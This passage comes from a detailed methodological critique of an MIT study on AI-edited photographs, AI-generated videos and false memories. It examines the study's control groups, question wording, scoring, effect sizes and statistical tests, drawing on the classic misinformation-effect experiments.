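| Confidence in wrong answers | 1.073 | 0.784 |
| Confidence in "unsure" answers | 2.791 | 0.425 |
| Confidence in right answers | 0.460 | 0.928 |

All six values of H are below 3. For wrong answers on the critical pictures, H was 34.2.

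This supports the team's view that the groups were comparable, and it ties the extra mistakes to the edited pictures. If odd-looking edits had made people careless or made them doubt all their memories, or if slow-loading clips had annoyed them, they should have done worse on the other 12 photographs too.

However, a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the groups were equal, because a small real difference could easily give the same result. A P-value of 0.715 means that if the groups were equal, chance would produce differences at least this large about 72% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 71.5% chance that they were equal.

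The preprint doesn't give the groups' averages on these 12 photographs. If answers varied about as much as on the critical pictures, a comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points, or 0.8 of a question, so the check would usually miss a real difference of half a question. A difference that small couldn't explain the 2.4 extra wrong answers among people who watched animated edits, but it could explain most of the gap of about 0.6 of a question between the control group and people who watched animated originals.

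The researchers would have needed an equivalence test to show that the groups were practically equal. They would have chosen in advance a difference too small to matter, such as half a question, and then checked whether the data ruled out anything larger. With 50 people in each group, the data would probably have been too imprecise to rule out larger differences.

### The second look at the true photographs

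The main weakness of the control group is that its participants saw the true version of every critical picture a second time. The difference between them and the groups that saw edits therefore combines the benefit of that second look with the harm from the edits.

Suppose the control group gets 20% of the questions wrong and people who saw edits get 40% wrong. How much harm the edits did depends on the error rate among people who saw the originals once and then no second version, which the experiment didn't measure.

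| Invented case | Wrong after seeing the truth twice | Wrong after seeing the truth once | Wrong after seeing an edit | Help from the second look | Harm from the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the edit matters | 20% | 20% | 40% | 0 points | 20 points |
| Both matter equally | 20% | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Only the second look matters | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20 points | 0 points |

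The researchers would see wrong answers double in all three cases. But if the edits and the second look matter equally, the edits increase wrong answers by only a third, from 30% to 40%, and if only the second look matters, the edits have no effect.

The check on the unedited pictures can't distinguish these cases, because all four groups saw those pictures a second time without edits. Any benefit from the second look would be the same for every group, so the groups would score equally whether it was large or zero.

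#### How much a true reminder can help

Other experiments suggest that the help can be considerable. *Cross-stage neural pattern similarity in the hippocampus predicts false memory* reports an experiment in which three groups of about 40 people received false, neutral or accurate information after an event. People who received accurate information remembered the original details best, followed by the neutral group and then the misled group. The order was reversed for false details, which the misled group accepted most often. On that measure, the misled group exceeded the neutral group by 2.45 standard deviations, and the neutral group exceeded the accurately informed group by 1.81. If the researchers had left out the neutral group and compared the misled group only with the accurately informed one, they could have overstated the harm by roughly 70%.

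*Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event* describes a similar pattern within the same people. On a recognition test, the odds of a right answer were 2.39 times as high for control details as for details on which participants had been misled, and 4.27 times as high for details that accurate information had confirmed. Someone who got half of the misled details right would get about 71% of the control details and 81% of the confirmed ones right. The accurate information would then account for roughly a third of the gap between misled and confirmed details.

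If the same were true of the picture study, people with no second look would have gotten about 25% of the questions wrong. Animated edits would then have increased wrong answers by about half, instead of doubling them. This is only an illustration, because a second look at a photograph might help more or less than the reminders in that experiment.

The same problem arises in Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), which reports on the 331-person Georgetown and University of Washington experiment on AI summaries. People who read an accurate summary correctly recalled key details 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read an inaccurate one. Neuroscience News describes this as a halving of accuracy, but it mentions no group that read no summary, so some of the difference may again be help from the accurate version.

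#### Signs that the edits did some harm

In the picture study, the edited stills seem to have given people a specific wrong answer. People who saw them gave about 1.5 fewer right answers than the control group and about 1.5 more wrong ones, while their "unsure" answers hardly changed. If they had only missed a reminder, some of the lost right answers should have become "unsure", since about 44% of the control group's answers that weren't right were "unsure". This is reasonable evidence that the edits themselves did harm, though it doesn't measure how much.

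The harm is an average across everyone who saw edits, so it may include people whose memory the edits improved as well as people they misled. In two experiments reported in *When Misinformation Improves Memory*, people watched slide shows and then read narratives that contained false details. Overall, the false details made memory worse. But when people noticed a change and still remembered it at the test, they recognised the original details better than they would have without the misinformation. Someone who noticed that an edit had removed the bride's smile might likewise remember the smile especially well.

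The second look can widen both gaps between edited and unedited versions, because in each pair only one group saw the true version of the critical pictures again. It can't explain the gap between edited stills and animated edits, since neither group did. The control group and the people who watched animated originals both got a second look at unedited pictures, but a generated video may be a poorer reminder than the photograph. People who watched animated originals might therefore have made more mistakes than the control group even if the videos did no harm.

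### The missing comparison group

A fifth group could have separated the benefit of seeing the originals again from the harm done by the edits. Its members would have seen the 24 originals once, then either nothing or a set of unrelated pictures, and then taken the same test. Comparing them with the control group would measure the benefit, and comparing them with people who saw edited stills would measure the harm.

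Showing this group unrelated pictures would be better than showing nothing, because the group would spend about as long looking at photographs as the others. A group that saw nothing would reach the test sooner, unless the researchers had them play Pac-Man for longer. With unrelated pictures, the cover story would have to change, because participants were told they would see "filtered" versions of the first set.

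Splitting the same 200 people into five groups of 40 would have widened the margins of error by only about 12%. The team used a similar five-group design in another experiment, which the MIT Media Lab lists alongside the picture study. In that experiment, 180 people read an article, then read an honest or misleading summary of it, discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot, or did neither. The group that did neither shows what people remember without a reminder. Each group had 36 people, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. The control group in Clark and Lewandowsky's deepfake experiments was comparable because its members couldn't hear the confession.

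Instead of adding a group, the researchers could have varied what happened to each photograph. With edited versions of all 24, they could have shown each person eight true photographs and eight edited ones in the second set and left out the other eight, changing which photographs had each role from person to person. Rotating only which photographs were edited, as many misinformation studies do with their misleading details, wouldn't have been enough. The unedited photographs would still have appeared twice, so the comparison would still have mixed the help from seeing a true photograph again with the harm from seeing an edited one.

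The right control group depends on the situation. Suppose a phone automatically edits a holiday photograph, and its owner looks at the result a year later. Without the edit, the owner would have seen the true photograph, so the existing control group is a fair comparison, and the whole gap is the effect of the edit. But someone who attended a protest and later finds a doctored picture of it online might otherwise have seen no picture at all. The right comparison for that person is a group shown no picture, which the experiment lacked, and the published gap probably overstates the harm. Pataranutaporn and colleagues discuss both kinds of situation and apply the same result to both.

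### Viewing time

The video groups had two minutes of clips to watch, so they may also have spent longer on the second set than people who viewed stills. The difference may have been small. Participants used "next" and "previous" buttons, so they may have been able to leave a clip before it ended, and some people will have lingered over the stills.

Viewing time is unlikely to explain the effect of editing, since each editing comparison is between two groups that saw the same format. It could distort both animation comparisons, but in opposite directions. More time with an edited picture gives people longer to learn the false detail, which would widen the gap between edited stills and animated edits. With an unedited picture, people have longer to learn the true detail, which should help those who watched animated originals do better than the control group.

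They did slightly worse, which suggests that longer viewing doesn't fully explain the extra mistakes in the video groups. Something about the clips, such as the details the software invented, may have hurt people's memory, though the gap is small enough to be chance. Averaging the two animation gaps, as above, also cancels some of the distortion from viewing time, so the 6-point average is a safer estimate of animation's effect than the 7.3-point gap between the two groups that saw edits.

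Showing every photograph and video for exactly five seconds would have removed the difference in viewing time. Another group could have watched a slow zoom across each unedited photograph, which would have added motion without adding anything invented by software. This would have helped show whether any harm from animated originals came from the motion or from the invented details. However, equal viewing times might be less realistic for social media. If people naturally look at videos for longer than at photographs, the extra time is part of how videos affect memory.

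## The memory test

The memory test had 24 questions, each shown with a copy of the original picture in which a mask hid the key detail. Participants answered "agree", "disagree" or "unsure", then rated their confidence.

This test is a good way to find out whether people who saw edits describe the originals less accurately, but it reveals little about why. People can give the same wrong answer because they forgot a detail, never noticed it, or remember the edited picture perfectly but think it was in the first set. Psychologists argued about this problem in the 1980s, and some of the tests they devised would suit the MIT pictures.

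### The questions and the masks

The supplement to the preprint by Pataranutaporn and colleagues includes questions such as "Did you remember seeing the bride smiling in the original picture?" and "Did you remember seeing a military vehicle in the picture?" Many of the questions would be useless without the masked copy of the picture beside them. Participants had looked through two sets of 24 pictures, and "a woman in the picture" could have referred to several of them. Four questions contain the word "military", and they ask about a vehicle, a uniform, a bodyguard and a military presence in general. Without the masked copy, some people would have answered about the wrong scene and made mistakes unrelated to the editing.

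The copy also serves as a memory cue. People often can't remember something until they see part of the setting where they first saw it. The bride's dress and the people around her may help participants remember her face, while the mask keeps them from seeing her expression on the screen.

A mask can still hint at what it covers. A mask cut to the outline of a vehicle would suggest a vehicle, and even a plain rectangle shows people where to look. The hint would mean more to someone who had just seen an edited-in vehicle at that spot than to someone who hadn't. The preprint doesn't describe the shape of the masks. A change in the time of day is especially hard to hide because it affects the light on everything in the scene, so the mask has to cover most of the picture or leave clues to the answer.

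The masked copies were stills, so they resembled the originals more closely than they resembled the video clips, which may have helped the two video groups. In *Avoiding Misinformation*, Abeles and Morton (1999) had 48 people read a description of a photograph and then look at the photograph itself. They compared memory tests in words with tests in pictures, and argued that people avoid misinformation better when the test has the same form as what they are trying to remember. If that applies here, a still cue should have helped people who watched animated edits remember the original photographs. They gave the most wrong answers anyway, so the choice of cue probably didn't cause their errors. People who saw edited stills had no such help, since both versions they had seen were stills.

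### What "Did you remember seeing" asks

Psychologists call this a recognition test. The researcher proposes a detail and people judge whether it was there, with further help in this case from the masked picture. In free recall, by contrast, people describe what they saw without help and leave out what they have forgotten.

Recognition questions can detect faint memories that people would never mention unprompted, but they also present the false detail. A participant who had seen the edited street might have described the original without any vehicle, yet agreed that it contained a "military vehicle" because the words seemed familiar. The number of wrong answers on the MIT test is therefore a poor guide to how many false details people would volunteer to a friend or a police officer.

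The wording also makes "disagree" ambiguous. Someone who disagrees that they "remember seeing" the bride smile may believe she wasn't smiling, or may just have no memory of a smile. Some people with no memory will have chosen "unsure", but "disagree" is also a truthful answer for them.

A person who remembers nothing and takes the question literally will be right about an added vehicle but wrong about a removed smile. The researchers balanced questions about things the edits had added with questions about things they had removed.

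| What the participant has in mind | Military vehicle (added by the edit) | Bride's smile (removed by the edit) |
|---|---|---|
| The original, correctly | Disagree (right) | Agree (right) |
| The edited version, taken for the original | Agree (wrong) | Disagree (wrong) |
| Nothing, and takes the question literally | Disagree (right) | Disagree (wrong) |

Balancing the questions does protect against some people's tendency to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes. If the questions about the 12 critical pictures were split evenly, someone who agreed with everything would get six wrong, and so would someone who disagreed with everything. The preprint doesn't give the exact split.

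But balance can't stop the literal reading from affecting the groups differently. The control group saw the bride's smile a second time and the editing groups didn't, so more people in the editing groups would have no memory of it, and some of them would choose "disagree". Their answers would look like false memories even though they had only missed a reminder. This weakens the argument that such people would have answered "unsure".

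The researchers could use their existing data to check whether the question wording explains the wrong answers, by counting mistakes about added and removed details separately. Taking the question literally can't by itself make someone wrongly agree that they remember an added vehicle. If the editing groups made many more mistakes than the control group about added details, the wording can't be the main explanation. The preprint doesn't include this comparison.

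Participants could also easily lose track of which version of a picture the questions were about. A heading above the list refers to the original images, but only the questions about the bride and the sun repeat the word "original". If participants saw the questions as the supplement prints them, some may have answered about the version they had seen last. This would not affect the control group's answers, because both of its versions were the same. In the editing groups, it would produce wrong answers only on the 12 critical pictures, even from people who remembered the originals correctly. Putting "original" in every question would have made this less likely.

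A few questions are unclear for reasons specific to them. For example, people who disagreed that they had seen "only one former US president" might have remembered two or none.

### The confidence scale

Participants rated their confidence from 1 ("extremely lacking confidence") through 4 ("neutral") to 7 ("extremely confident"). These ratings help distinguish a wrong answer that was probably close to a guess, such as one rated 2, from one the person seems willing to stand by, such as one rated 7.

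The ratings measure confidence in the answer, however, and people can be sure of an answer without having a clear memory. Someone who has no memory of a smile may be extremely confident that they don't remember one. A rating that follows "unsure" is even harder to interpret, because a 7 might mean that the person is certain they don't know, and a 1 might mean nearly the same thing, that they have no idea.

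The labels on the confidence scale also don't correspond to specific levels of accuracy. If participants had given the percentage chance that they were right, the researchers could have checked whether answers rated at 80% were right about 80% of the time. With labels such as "somewhat confident", they can compare ratings between groups but can't measure how overconfident any group was.

### How source confusion produces a wrong answer

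Suppose a participant sees a photograph of a street with no military vehicle in it. A few minutes later, the second set includes the same street with a vehicle by the kerb. At the test, the masked copy reminds the participant of the vehicle, and they correctly remember its colour and where it stood. But they then wrongly agree that the vehicle was in the original photograph.

The mistake lies in deciding where the memory came from. Researchers who study this process, called source monitoring, hold that people infer a memory's source from what the memory is like. People usually remember something they read in less visual detail than something they saw, and when they remember something they imagined, they may also remember some of the effort of imagining it.

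In the 1978 experiments by Loftus and colleagues, people could at least ask themselves whether they had seen the yield sign or read about it. The MIT participants had few clues of this kind, since both sets showed the same street on the same screen, with the same buttons. People who saw edited stills had no such difference to go on, but those who watched animated edits could try to remember whether the vehicle, or the scene around it, had been moving.

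Confidence ratings can't identify source confusion, because someone who vividly remembers the vehicle and someone who has forgotten the empty street both have good reason to give a 7.

### The dispute over what the errors mean

Loftus concluded from her early experiments that information learned after an event can change the memory of it. A person who saw a stop sign and then read about a yield sign might remember seeing the yield sign, with the memory of the stop sign lost or inaccessible.

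In 1985, Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that the experiments didn't show that people's memories had been altered. Some people never notice the stop sign, so they have no reason to doubt a written account that mentions a yield sign. Others remember both signs but trust the account more than their own memory, or give the answer they think the experimenter wants. People in both groups choose the yield sign even though their memory of the stop sign hasn't been changed.

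To test this, McCloskey and Zaragoza showed people slides of a maintenance man who came into an office and repaired a chair. In one version he used a hammer. Other participants saw him use a wrench or a screwdriver, so that no one tool could skew the result. Some of the people who saw the hammer then read an account that called it a screwdriver, while a control group read one that just called it a tool. On the standard test, people chose between the hammer and the screwdriver. On a modified test, they chose between the hammer and a wrench, which had not appeared in their slides or the account. If reading "screwdriver" had damaged the memory of the hammer, the misled people should have done worse than the control group on both tests.

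| Choice at the test | Control group, right answers | Misled group, right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer or screwdriver (standard test) | 75% | 37% |
| Hammer or wrench (modified test) | 75% | 72% |

Averaged over six experiments, the large effect on the standard test almost disappeared on the modified one, and McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no need to assume any damage to memory.

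Simple arithmetic shows how this could happen, assuming that people either remember the hammer or guess. If 50 out of 100 control participants remember it and half of the others guess right, 75 answer correctly, as in the table. If 50 out of 100 misled participants also remember it, but the other 50 all choose the screwdriver because they have just read about it, the score falls to 50, although nobody has forgotten anything. The score falls further, to 37, if 13 of the people who remember the hammer also choose the screwdriver. If the test offers a wrench instead of the screwdriver, those 13 choose the hammer and half of the 50 who never knew guess right, so the score returns to 75.

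Loftus objected that the modified test was not sensitive enough to detect small amounts of damage, and the same arithmetic supports her. Suppose those 13 people really had lost the hammer. Then 37 would remember it, 63 would guess, and the score on the modified test would be about 69%. Losing a quarter of the memories would lower the score by only six or seven points, because half of the people who had forgotten would guess right. The three-point drop in the table could be due to chance, or it could mean that six of the 50 memories had been lost.

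She also pointed out that the modified test does not allow for blends, which are memories that combine features of both versions. Blends seem likely with pictures. Someone who saw a scene at midday and then an edited version set at dusk might remember late afternoon, and neither the modified test nor the MIT question about the sun would detect such a blend.

#### Yes-or-no tests

Robert Belli changed the test again in 1989. His participants answered yes or no about a single tool, either the hammer from the slides or a wrench they had not seen. Someone who has no memory of the hammer and has accepted the screwdriver from the misleading account will wrongly say no to the hammer, but will also correctly say no to the wrench. If misleading information only filled gaps in memory, the extra errors on the hammer should roughly equal the extra correct answers on the wrench. Belli found that the extra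 errors were more numerous, and concluded that the misleading account had interfered with memory as well as filling gaps.

Tversky and Tuchin (1989), in *A Reconciliation of the Evidence on Eyewitness Testimony*, also replaced the choice between two tools with yes-or-no questions, and likewise concluded that misleading information makes the original harder to remember. But this format brings back a problem that the modified test had removed, because a person who remembers both tools but trusts the written account will answer no when asked about the hammer.

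Response time provides evidence that doesn't depend on which answer people choose. In an experiment that used the modified test, misled people were as accurate as the control group but took longer to answer. Something evidently made answering harder for them, even when they correctly chose the hammer.

#### Asking about the source

In 1989, D. Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson showed participants a picture and then had them read a text that mentioned things the picture didn't contain. Some took a yes-or-no test on what had been in the picture, and misled participants wrongly said yes to the suggested items more often than the control group did. Others had to say whether each item had been in the picture, the text, both or neither, and the misinformation effect disappeared in that group.

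The people who took the yes-or-no test had presumably stored the same information, so many of them could have worked out that an item came from the text, but they hadn't asked themselves where it came from. Lindsay and Johnson ran the test soon after the text, and people might well do worse a week later, once they had forgotten where they read things. That doesn't make the result less relevant to the MIT test, which also came within minutes.

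Loftus came to consider the new memory more important than what happened to the old one. A witness who sincerely reports a screwdriver will mislead a court whether or not some trace of the hammer survives. This is a good argument about the harm misinformation does, but it doesn't settle whether an edited photograph changes the memory of the original, as the words "distort recollection" in the MIT paper's title suggest.

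### What the MIT test leaves open

The MIT questions are close to a yes-or-no test and often include the misleading detail, so every explanation that McCloskey and Zaragoza raised could apply. The cover story about a filter adds another, because people don't expect a filter to add a military vehicle to a street scene. Someone who remembered the vehicle from the second set, and nothing in particular from the first, could sensibly infer that it had been in the first set too.

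Gap-filling fits the published totals surprisingly well, including the finding that people who saw edited stills gave about 1.5 fewer right answers and 1.5 more wrong ones than the control group. If people in both groups had remembered nothing of the original detail for one critical picture in eight, and had answered from the second set, the control group would have been right, because its second set matched the originals, and the edited-stills group would have been wrong. That alone would produce the whole difference. For animated edits, the share would have to be about one picture in five. Gaps on this scale are plausible because people looked at the originals so briefly.

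The difference between the groups isn't, by itself, evidence that any edit overwrote a memory someone already had. Some memories may well have changed, but people may also have filled gaps in their memory with edited details, which would still leave them wrong about what they saw.

### Tests that would narrow the explanations

The simplest addition would be a source question like Lindsay and Johnson's, with the options "first set", "second set", "both" and "neither". A modified test would offer the original detail and a new one. Suppose the edit that removed a man's military uniform put him in a suit. The researchers could use a source question to ask where participants had seen him in a suit, or a modified test to have them choose between the uniform and a tracksuit. Everyone in this table would wrongly disagree on the existing question about the uniform.

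| Why the participant disagrees | "Where did you see him in a suit?" | Uniform or tracksuit? |
|---|---|---|
| The edit has replaced the memory of the uniform | First set or both | Guesses |
| Never noticed his clothes in the original, and fills the gap | Second set, or both by inference | Guesses |
| Remembers the suit and hasn't stopped to think where it was | Second set, once prompted | Uniform, if it comes to mind |
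| Remembers both outfits but trusts the second set more | Both or second set | Uniform |
| Thinks the question is about the latest picture | Second set | Uniform |

Neither test separates all five cases. The modified test would also need a fifth group, which the experiment lacked, that saw the originals once and then unrelated pictures. If people who saw the edit chose the uniform less often than that group did, gaps in memory couldn't explain the difference.

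The modified test works better for details that were replaced than for details that were added. For the street scene, participants would have to choose between an empty kerb and, say, a delivery van. Someone who remembers the military vehicle might pick the van because it is the closer match. McCloskey and Zaragoza avoided this problem by using three tools that were about equally similar to one another.

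If the test asked which set of pictures a detail came from, "both" would usually be the right answer, because almost everything in the originals was also in the second set. People might then start choosing "both" by default. *Retrieval Can Increase or Decrease Suggestibility Depending on How Memory is Tested* reports three experiments in which people took an extra memory test before they were given the misinformation. The extra test helped them tell sources apart when every item on the final source test had come from only one source, but it made them confuse sources more when some items had come from more than one. How well people seem to track sources can therefore depend on which other items are on the test. The MIT team would need to add questions about details that appeared in only one set and details that appeared in neither, and check that people didn't answer "both" to everything.

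Asking about the source also warns people that the two sets might differ. People scrolling through pictures on a phone get no such warning, so the existing questions may be closer to everyday life. The researchers could use both formats by giving half of each group the existing questions and the other half the source question. If the effect of the edits were much smaller in the half asked about sources, much of it would be confusion that a simple prompt can correct. A court or a newspaper could then reduce the damage by asking people where they had seen something. If the effect stayed the same, such a prompt would be of little use, and the case for altered memories would be stronger.

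## How wrong answers became a count of false memories

Pataranutaporn and colleagues scored each answer by comparing it with the original photograph, regardless of why the participant gave it. They counted a wrong answer as a false memory, "unsure" as an uncertain memory, and a right answer as a "non-false" memory. A participant's false-memory rate is the number of wrong answers on the 12 critical pictures divided by 12.

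### Scoring one participant

Take an invented participant who saw edited stills. The table shows her answers to five questions that match known edits.

| Did she remember seeing... | What the edit did | Right answer | Her answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a military vehicle? | Added one | Disagree | Agree | False memory |
| a sign on the street? | Added a stop sign | Disagree | Disagree | Non-false |
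| a man in military uniform? | Removed the uniform | Agree | Disagree | False memory |
| the bride smiling? | Removed the smile | Agree | Unsure | Uncertain |
| snow on all the land, with no ocean water? | Removed the melted ice | Disagree | Disagree | Non-false |

Suppose that on the other seven critical pictures she gives two wrong answers, one "unsure" and four right answers. Her totals are then four false memories, two uncertain ones and six non-false ones. Her false-memory rate is 4 out of 12, or 33%, close to the average for the people who actually saw edited stills.

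Her confidence does not affect this count. She may be extremely sure about the vehicle and almost guessing about the uniform, but each mistake adds one. Only a separate measure, the weighted score, combines answers with confidence.

An "unsure" answer never counts as a false memory, so someone who chose it 12 times would have a rate of zero, the same as someone who remembered every picture correctly. A group that answered "unsure" more often could therefore seem to have fewer false memories without remembering any better.

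### Two kinds of mistake

The hypothetical participant reported a vehicle that was not in the original picture and failed to report a uniform that was there. Each mistake counts as one false memory.

Her answer about the vehicle is a false memory in the usual sense, since she says she remembers something she never saw in that photograph. Her answer about the uniform is harder to classify. She may clearly remember the man in other clothes, which would also be a false memory. But if she took the question literally and just has no memory of a uniform, the scoring rule counts ordinary forgetting as a false memory.

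These errors would have quite different effects in a police interview. A witness who describes a military vehicle that wasn't there gives the police a false lead, while one who doesn't recall a uniform leaves out a detail they may still learn from someone else.

Some edits don't fit neatly into either category. Anyone who wrongly agreed that snow covered all the land would be both reporting absent snow and missing the water. A wrong answer about the runner whose ethnicity the researchers changed would also combine the two errors.

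Two people can therefore both have a false-memory rate of 33% for different reasons. One might report four things that weren't in the originals, while the other overlooks four things that were and may not have described anything false. The published averages combine both kinds of mistake, so they don't measure how many invented details people remembered.

### The results for each group

The table gives the average number of wrong, right and "unsure" answers on the 12 critical pictures. The preprint reports the first two averages, and the "unsure" average is 12 minus their sum.

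| Group | People | Wrong | Unsure | Right | False-memory rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 49 | 2.265 | 1.796 | 7.939 | 18.9% |
| Animated originals | 50 | 2.840 | 2.180 | 6.980 | 23.7% |
| Edited stills | 51 | 3.765 | 1.765 | 6.471 | 31.4% |
| Animated edits | 50 | 4.640 | 2.100 | 5.260 | 38.7% |

The averages for wrong answers imply these group sizes, and the right answers fit them too, since 389 among 49 people give an average of 7.939 and 330 among 51 give 6.471. If software had assigned each participant independently, the group sizes would typically have differed from 50 by about six people, so the researchers probably used a setting that kept the groups nearly equal.

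The groups used "unsure" about equally often. The test for a difference gave H = 0.903. The preprint prints the P-value as 8.246, but a probability can't exceed 1. The correct value for this H is 0.8246, so the decimal point is misplaced. The conclusion that the groups didn't differ significantly is still correct.

Leaving out the "unsure" answers barely changes the comparison. Of the remaining answers about the critical pictures, 22% were wrong in the control group, compared with 29% for animated originals, 37% for edited stills and 47% for animated edits. The rate for animated edits is 2.11 times the control group's, slightly more than the published 2.05, and only slightly below the 50% expected from guessing.

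### Guesses and the control group's mistakes

The option to answer "unsure" doesn't prevent guessing. Someone with no idea whether a vehicle was on the street might guess "agree," which would count as a false memory, or "disagree," which would count as a non-false one. "Non-false" is a good name for the right answers because it doesn't imply that the person remembered anything.

The control group gives some idea of how common guessing could have been. Its 49 members gave 588 answers on the critical pictures, of which 111 were wrong, 88 were "unsure" and 389 were right. If every wrong answer was a guess, and guesses were right half the time, then another 111 guesses were right, and the remaining 278 answers, or 47% of the total, came from memory. The real number of guesses was probably lower, because people also misremember unedited photographs. A few badly worded questions may have caused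 mistakes too.

Flam calls the control group's mistakes unsurprising, given how hard it is to remember 24 different pictures. Those mistakes are the baseline for the other groups. At the control group's rate, 50 people would give about 113 wrong answers. The 50 who watched animated edits gave 232, about 119 more than the baseline. These extra wrong answers were about half of the group's total, and they may partly reflect the control group's second look at the true photographs. Extra answers made up about 40% of the wrong answers for edited stills and about 20% for animated originals.

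Nobody can tell which of the 232 answers were caused by the edits. A person who wrongly remembers a military vehicle may have got it from the edited video, or may have made the same mistake without seeing the video. It would therefore be misleading to say that AI implanted 4.64 false memories in the average person who watched animated edits, because the increase was about 2.4.

If this group's 232 wrong answers were all unlucky guesses, another 232 right answers would have been lucky ones. That would leave only 31 of the group's 600 answers, or about 5%, that came from memory. It is hard to believe that people remembered so little of photographs they had seen a few minutes earlier. More likely, the edited details led people toward the wrong answer.

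This also makes it unlikely that the missing second look explains the whole gap. People who had only missed a reminder would have had no reason to prefer the edited version, so their guesses should have been right about half the time. This assumes the questions were split evenly between added and removed details. If most were about removed details, people who had forgotten them could have been wrong more than half the time by choosing "disagree".

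The argument is much weaker for edited stills. By the same calculation, 138 of 612 answers (23%) came from memory. That is lower than the control group's 47%, but not low enough to rule out forgetting and guessing.

### Twice as many, or 2.4 more

People in the control group got an average of 2.265 of the 12 questions wrong, and people who watched animated edits got 4.640 wrong. The difference is 2.375 questions, and the ratio is the headline figure of 2.05. The effect looks smaller when measured by right answers, which were about a third lower with animated edits (5.3, compared with 7.9 in the control group).

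A ratio depends heavily on how many mistakes the control group makes. Suppose animated edits always add 2.4 wrong answers. The researchers would report 3.4 times as many false memories if the questions were easier and the control group averaged one mistake, but only about 1.5 times as many if the questions were harder and it averaged five. The difference in wrong answers between the groups is therefore a better guide to the size of the effect than the ratio, although very easy or very hard questions could change the difference too.

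Both figures are also less precise than they look. The table shows approximate 95% confidence intervals in brackets, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations.

| Compared with the control group | Ratio of wrong answers | Extra wrong answers in 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Animated originals | 1.25 (0.9 to 1.7) | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
| Edited stills | 1.66 (1.3 to 2.1) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.2) |
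| Animated edits | 2.05 (1.6 to 2.6) | 2.4 (1.6 to 3.2) |

The preprint gives the ratio for edited stills as 1.67, but dividing its averages gives 1.66. For animated edits, the data are consistent with an increase of anywhere from 60% to 160%. This range accounts for chance differences in who took part, but not for the choice of the 12 pictures.

A false-memory rate is the percentage of a group's answers that were wrong, so a rate of 38.7% doesn't mean that 38.7% of participants had false memories. The preprint doesn't report how many people had no false memories, or how many had an unusually large number.

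Individual scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 questions in the control group, which saw only unedited photographs, and 2.3 among people who watched videos made from edited ones. If scores in both groups roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who had watched the videos would have more wrong answers than a randomly chosen member of the control group about 75% of the time. The two would tie about 10% of the time, and the person from the control group would have more wrong answers about 15% of the time.

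Luck explains only part of this variation. If everyone who watched animated edits had the same 38.7% chance of getting each question wrong, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 questions. The actual standard deviation of 2.3 suggests that some people were considerably more prone to mistakes than others. They may have been easier to mislead or looked less carefully at the originals.

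### Which differences are statistically significant

The researchers first used a Kruskal-Wallis test to check whether the four groups differed at all in their number of wrong answers. It gave H = 34.157 and a P-value of about 0.0000002. If the second set of pictures had made no difference, chance would produce results this uneven about once in 5 million experiments.

That result doesn't show which groups differ, so the researchers used Dunn's test, which compares the groups in pairs. Four groups make six pairs, and testing all six makes a misleading result more likely to occur by chance, so the researchers adjusted the P-values to compensate. The table shows the adjusted values listed in the preprint, with a dash for pairs that it doesn't list as significant.

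| Pair | Gap in wrong answers | P for wrong answers | P for right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group and animated edits | 2.4 | 0.00000008 | 0.00000006 |
| Animated originals and animated edits | 1.8 | 0.00006 | 0.0005 |
| Control group and edited stills | 1.5 | 0.00025 | 0.005 |
| Animated originals and edited stills | 0.9 | – | – |
| Edited stills and animated edits | 0.9 | – | 0.008 |
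| Control group and animated originals | 0.6 | – | – |

In all three pairs of groups with a significant gap in wrong answers, only one group had seen edits. Flam was therefore mistaken to write that people "exposed to any level of AI manipulation" had significantly more false memories. People who watched animated originals averaged 0.6 more wrong answers than the control group, but that gap could easily be chance. Flam also wrote that the most misleading videos were made from entirely AI-generated images, but they were made from real photographs, half of which had AI edits.

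The missing P-value for edited stills and animated edits isn't evidence that motion makes no difference. An ordinary t-test, which compares averages, gives a P-value of about 0.04 when calculated from the published figures. That is just under the usual 5% limit, but it doesn't allow for the other five comparisons, so whether the difference counts as significant depends on the choice of test and correction.

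The gap in right answers between these two groups is larger, at about 1.2. People who watched animated edits gave 0.9 more wrong answers and 0.3 more "unsure" ones. The count of false memories includes only the wrong answers, so it leaves out about a quarter of the drop in right answers.

### Editing and animation as separate effects

Editing raised the false-memory rate by an average of about 14 percentage points, and animation raised it by about 6. The preprint doesn't give a margin of error for these averages, but its standard deviations are enough to calculate one. Dividing each group's standard deviation by the square root of its size gives standard errors of 2.0, 2.6, 2.2 and 2.7 points for the four groups, in the order of the results table. Squaring these, adding them, taking the square root and halving the result gives a standard error of 2.4 points for either average effect, and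 a 95% margin of error of just under 5 points. The effect of editing is therefore probably between 9 and 18 points. The effect of animation could be very small, since its range comes much closer to zero.

Whether editing and animation reinforce each other depends partly on how one expects their effects to combine. The control group averaged 2.265 wrong answers. Edited stills added 1.5 to that, and animated originals added 0.6. If the effects simply add up, people who watched animated edits should have averaged about 4.3 wrong answers. They averaged 4.64, which looks like slight reinforcement. But if editing multiplies the number of wrong answers by 1.66 and animation multiplies it by 1.25, the expected average is about 4.7, and the actual result is slightly lower.

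The experiment had far too few participants to distinguish between these accounts. On the additive account, the apparent reinforcement is only 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Reducing that margin to 2.5 points would take around 2,800 participants instead of 200.

Editing and animation may affect memory differently. Editing reduced right answers by an average of 13 percentage points, and wrong answers rose by almost as much. Animation reduced right answers by 9 points, while wrong answers rose by about 6 and "unsure" answers by 3. The rise in "unsure" answers may be due to chance, because the groups didn't differ significantly on them. If it is real, one possible explanation is that an edit supplies a specific false detail, while motion also makes the original harder to recall.

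## Confidence, subgroups and the statistical tests

### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants rated their confidence in every answer from 1 to 7, so Pataranutaporn and colleagues could also compare how sure the groups were of their wrong answers about the critical pictures.

| Group | Average confidence in wrong answers | Standard deviation | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 4.536 | 2.041 | – |
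| Animated originals | 4.383 | 2.220 | 0.97 |
| Edited stills | 5.027 | 1.092 | 1.11 |
| Animated edits | 5.412 | 1.449 | 1.19 |

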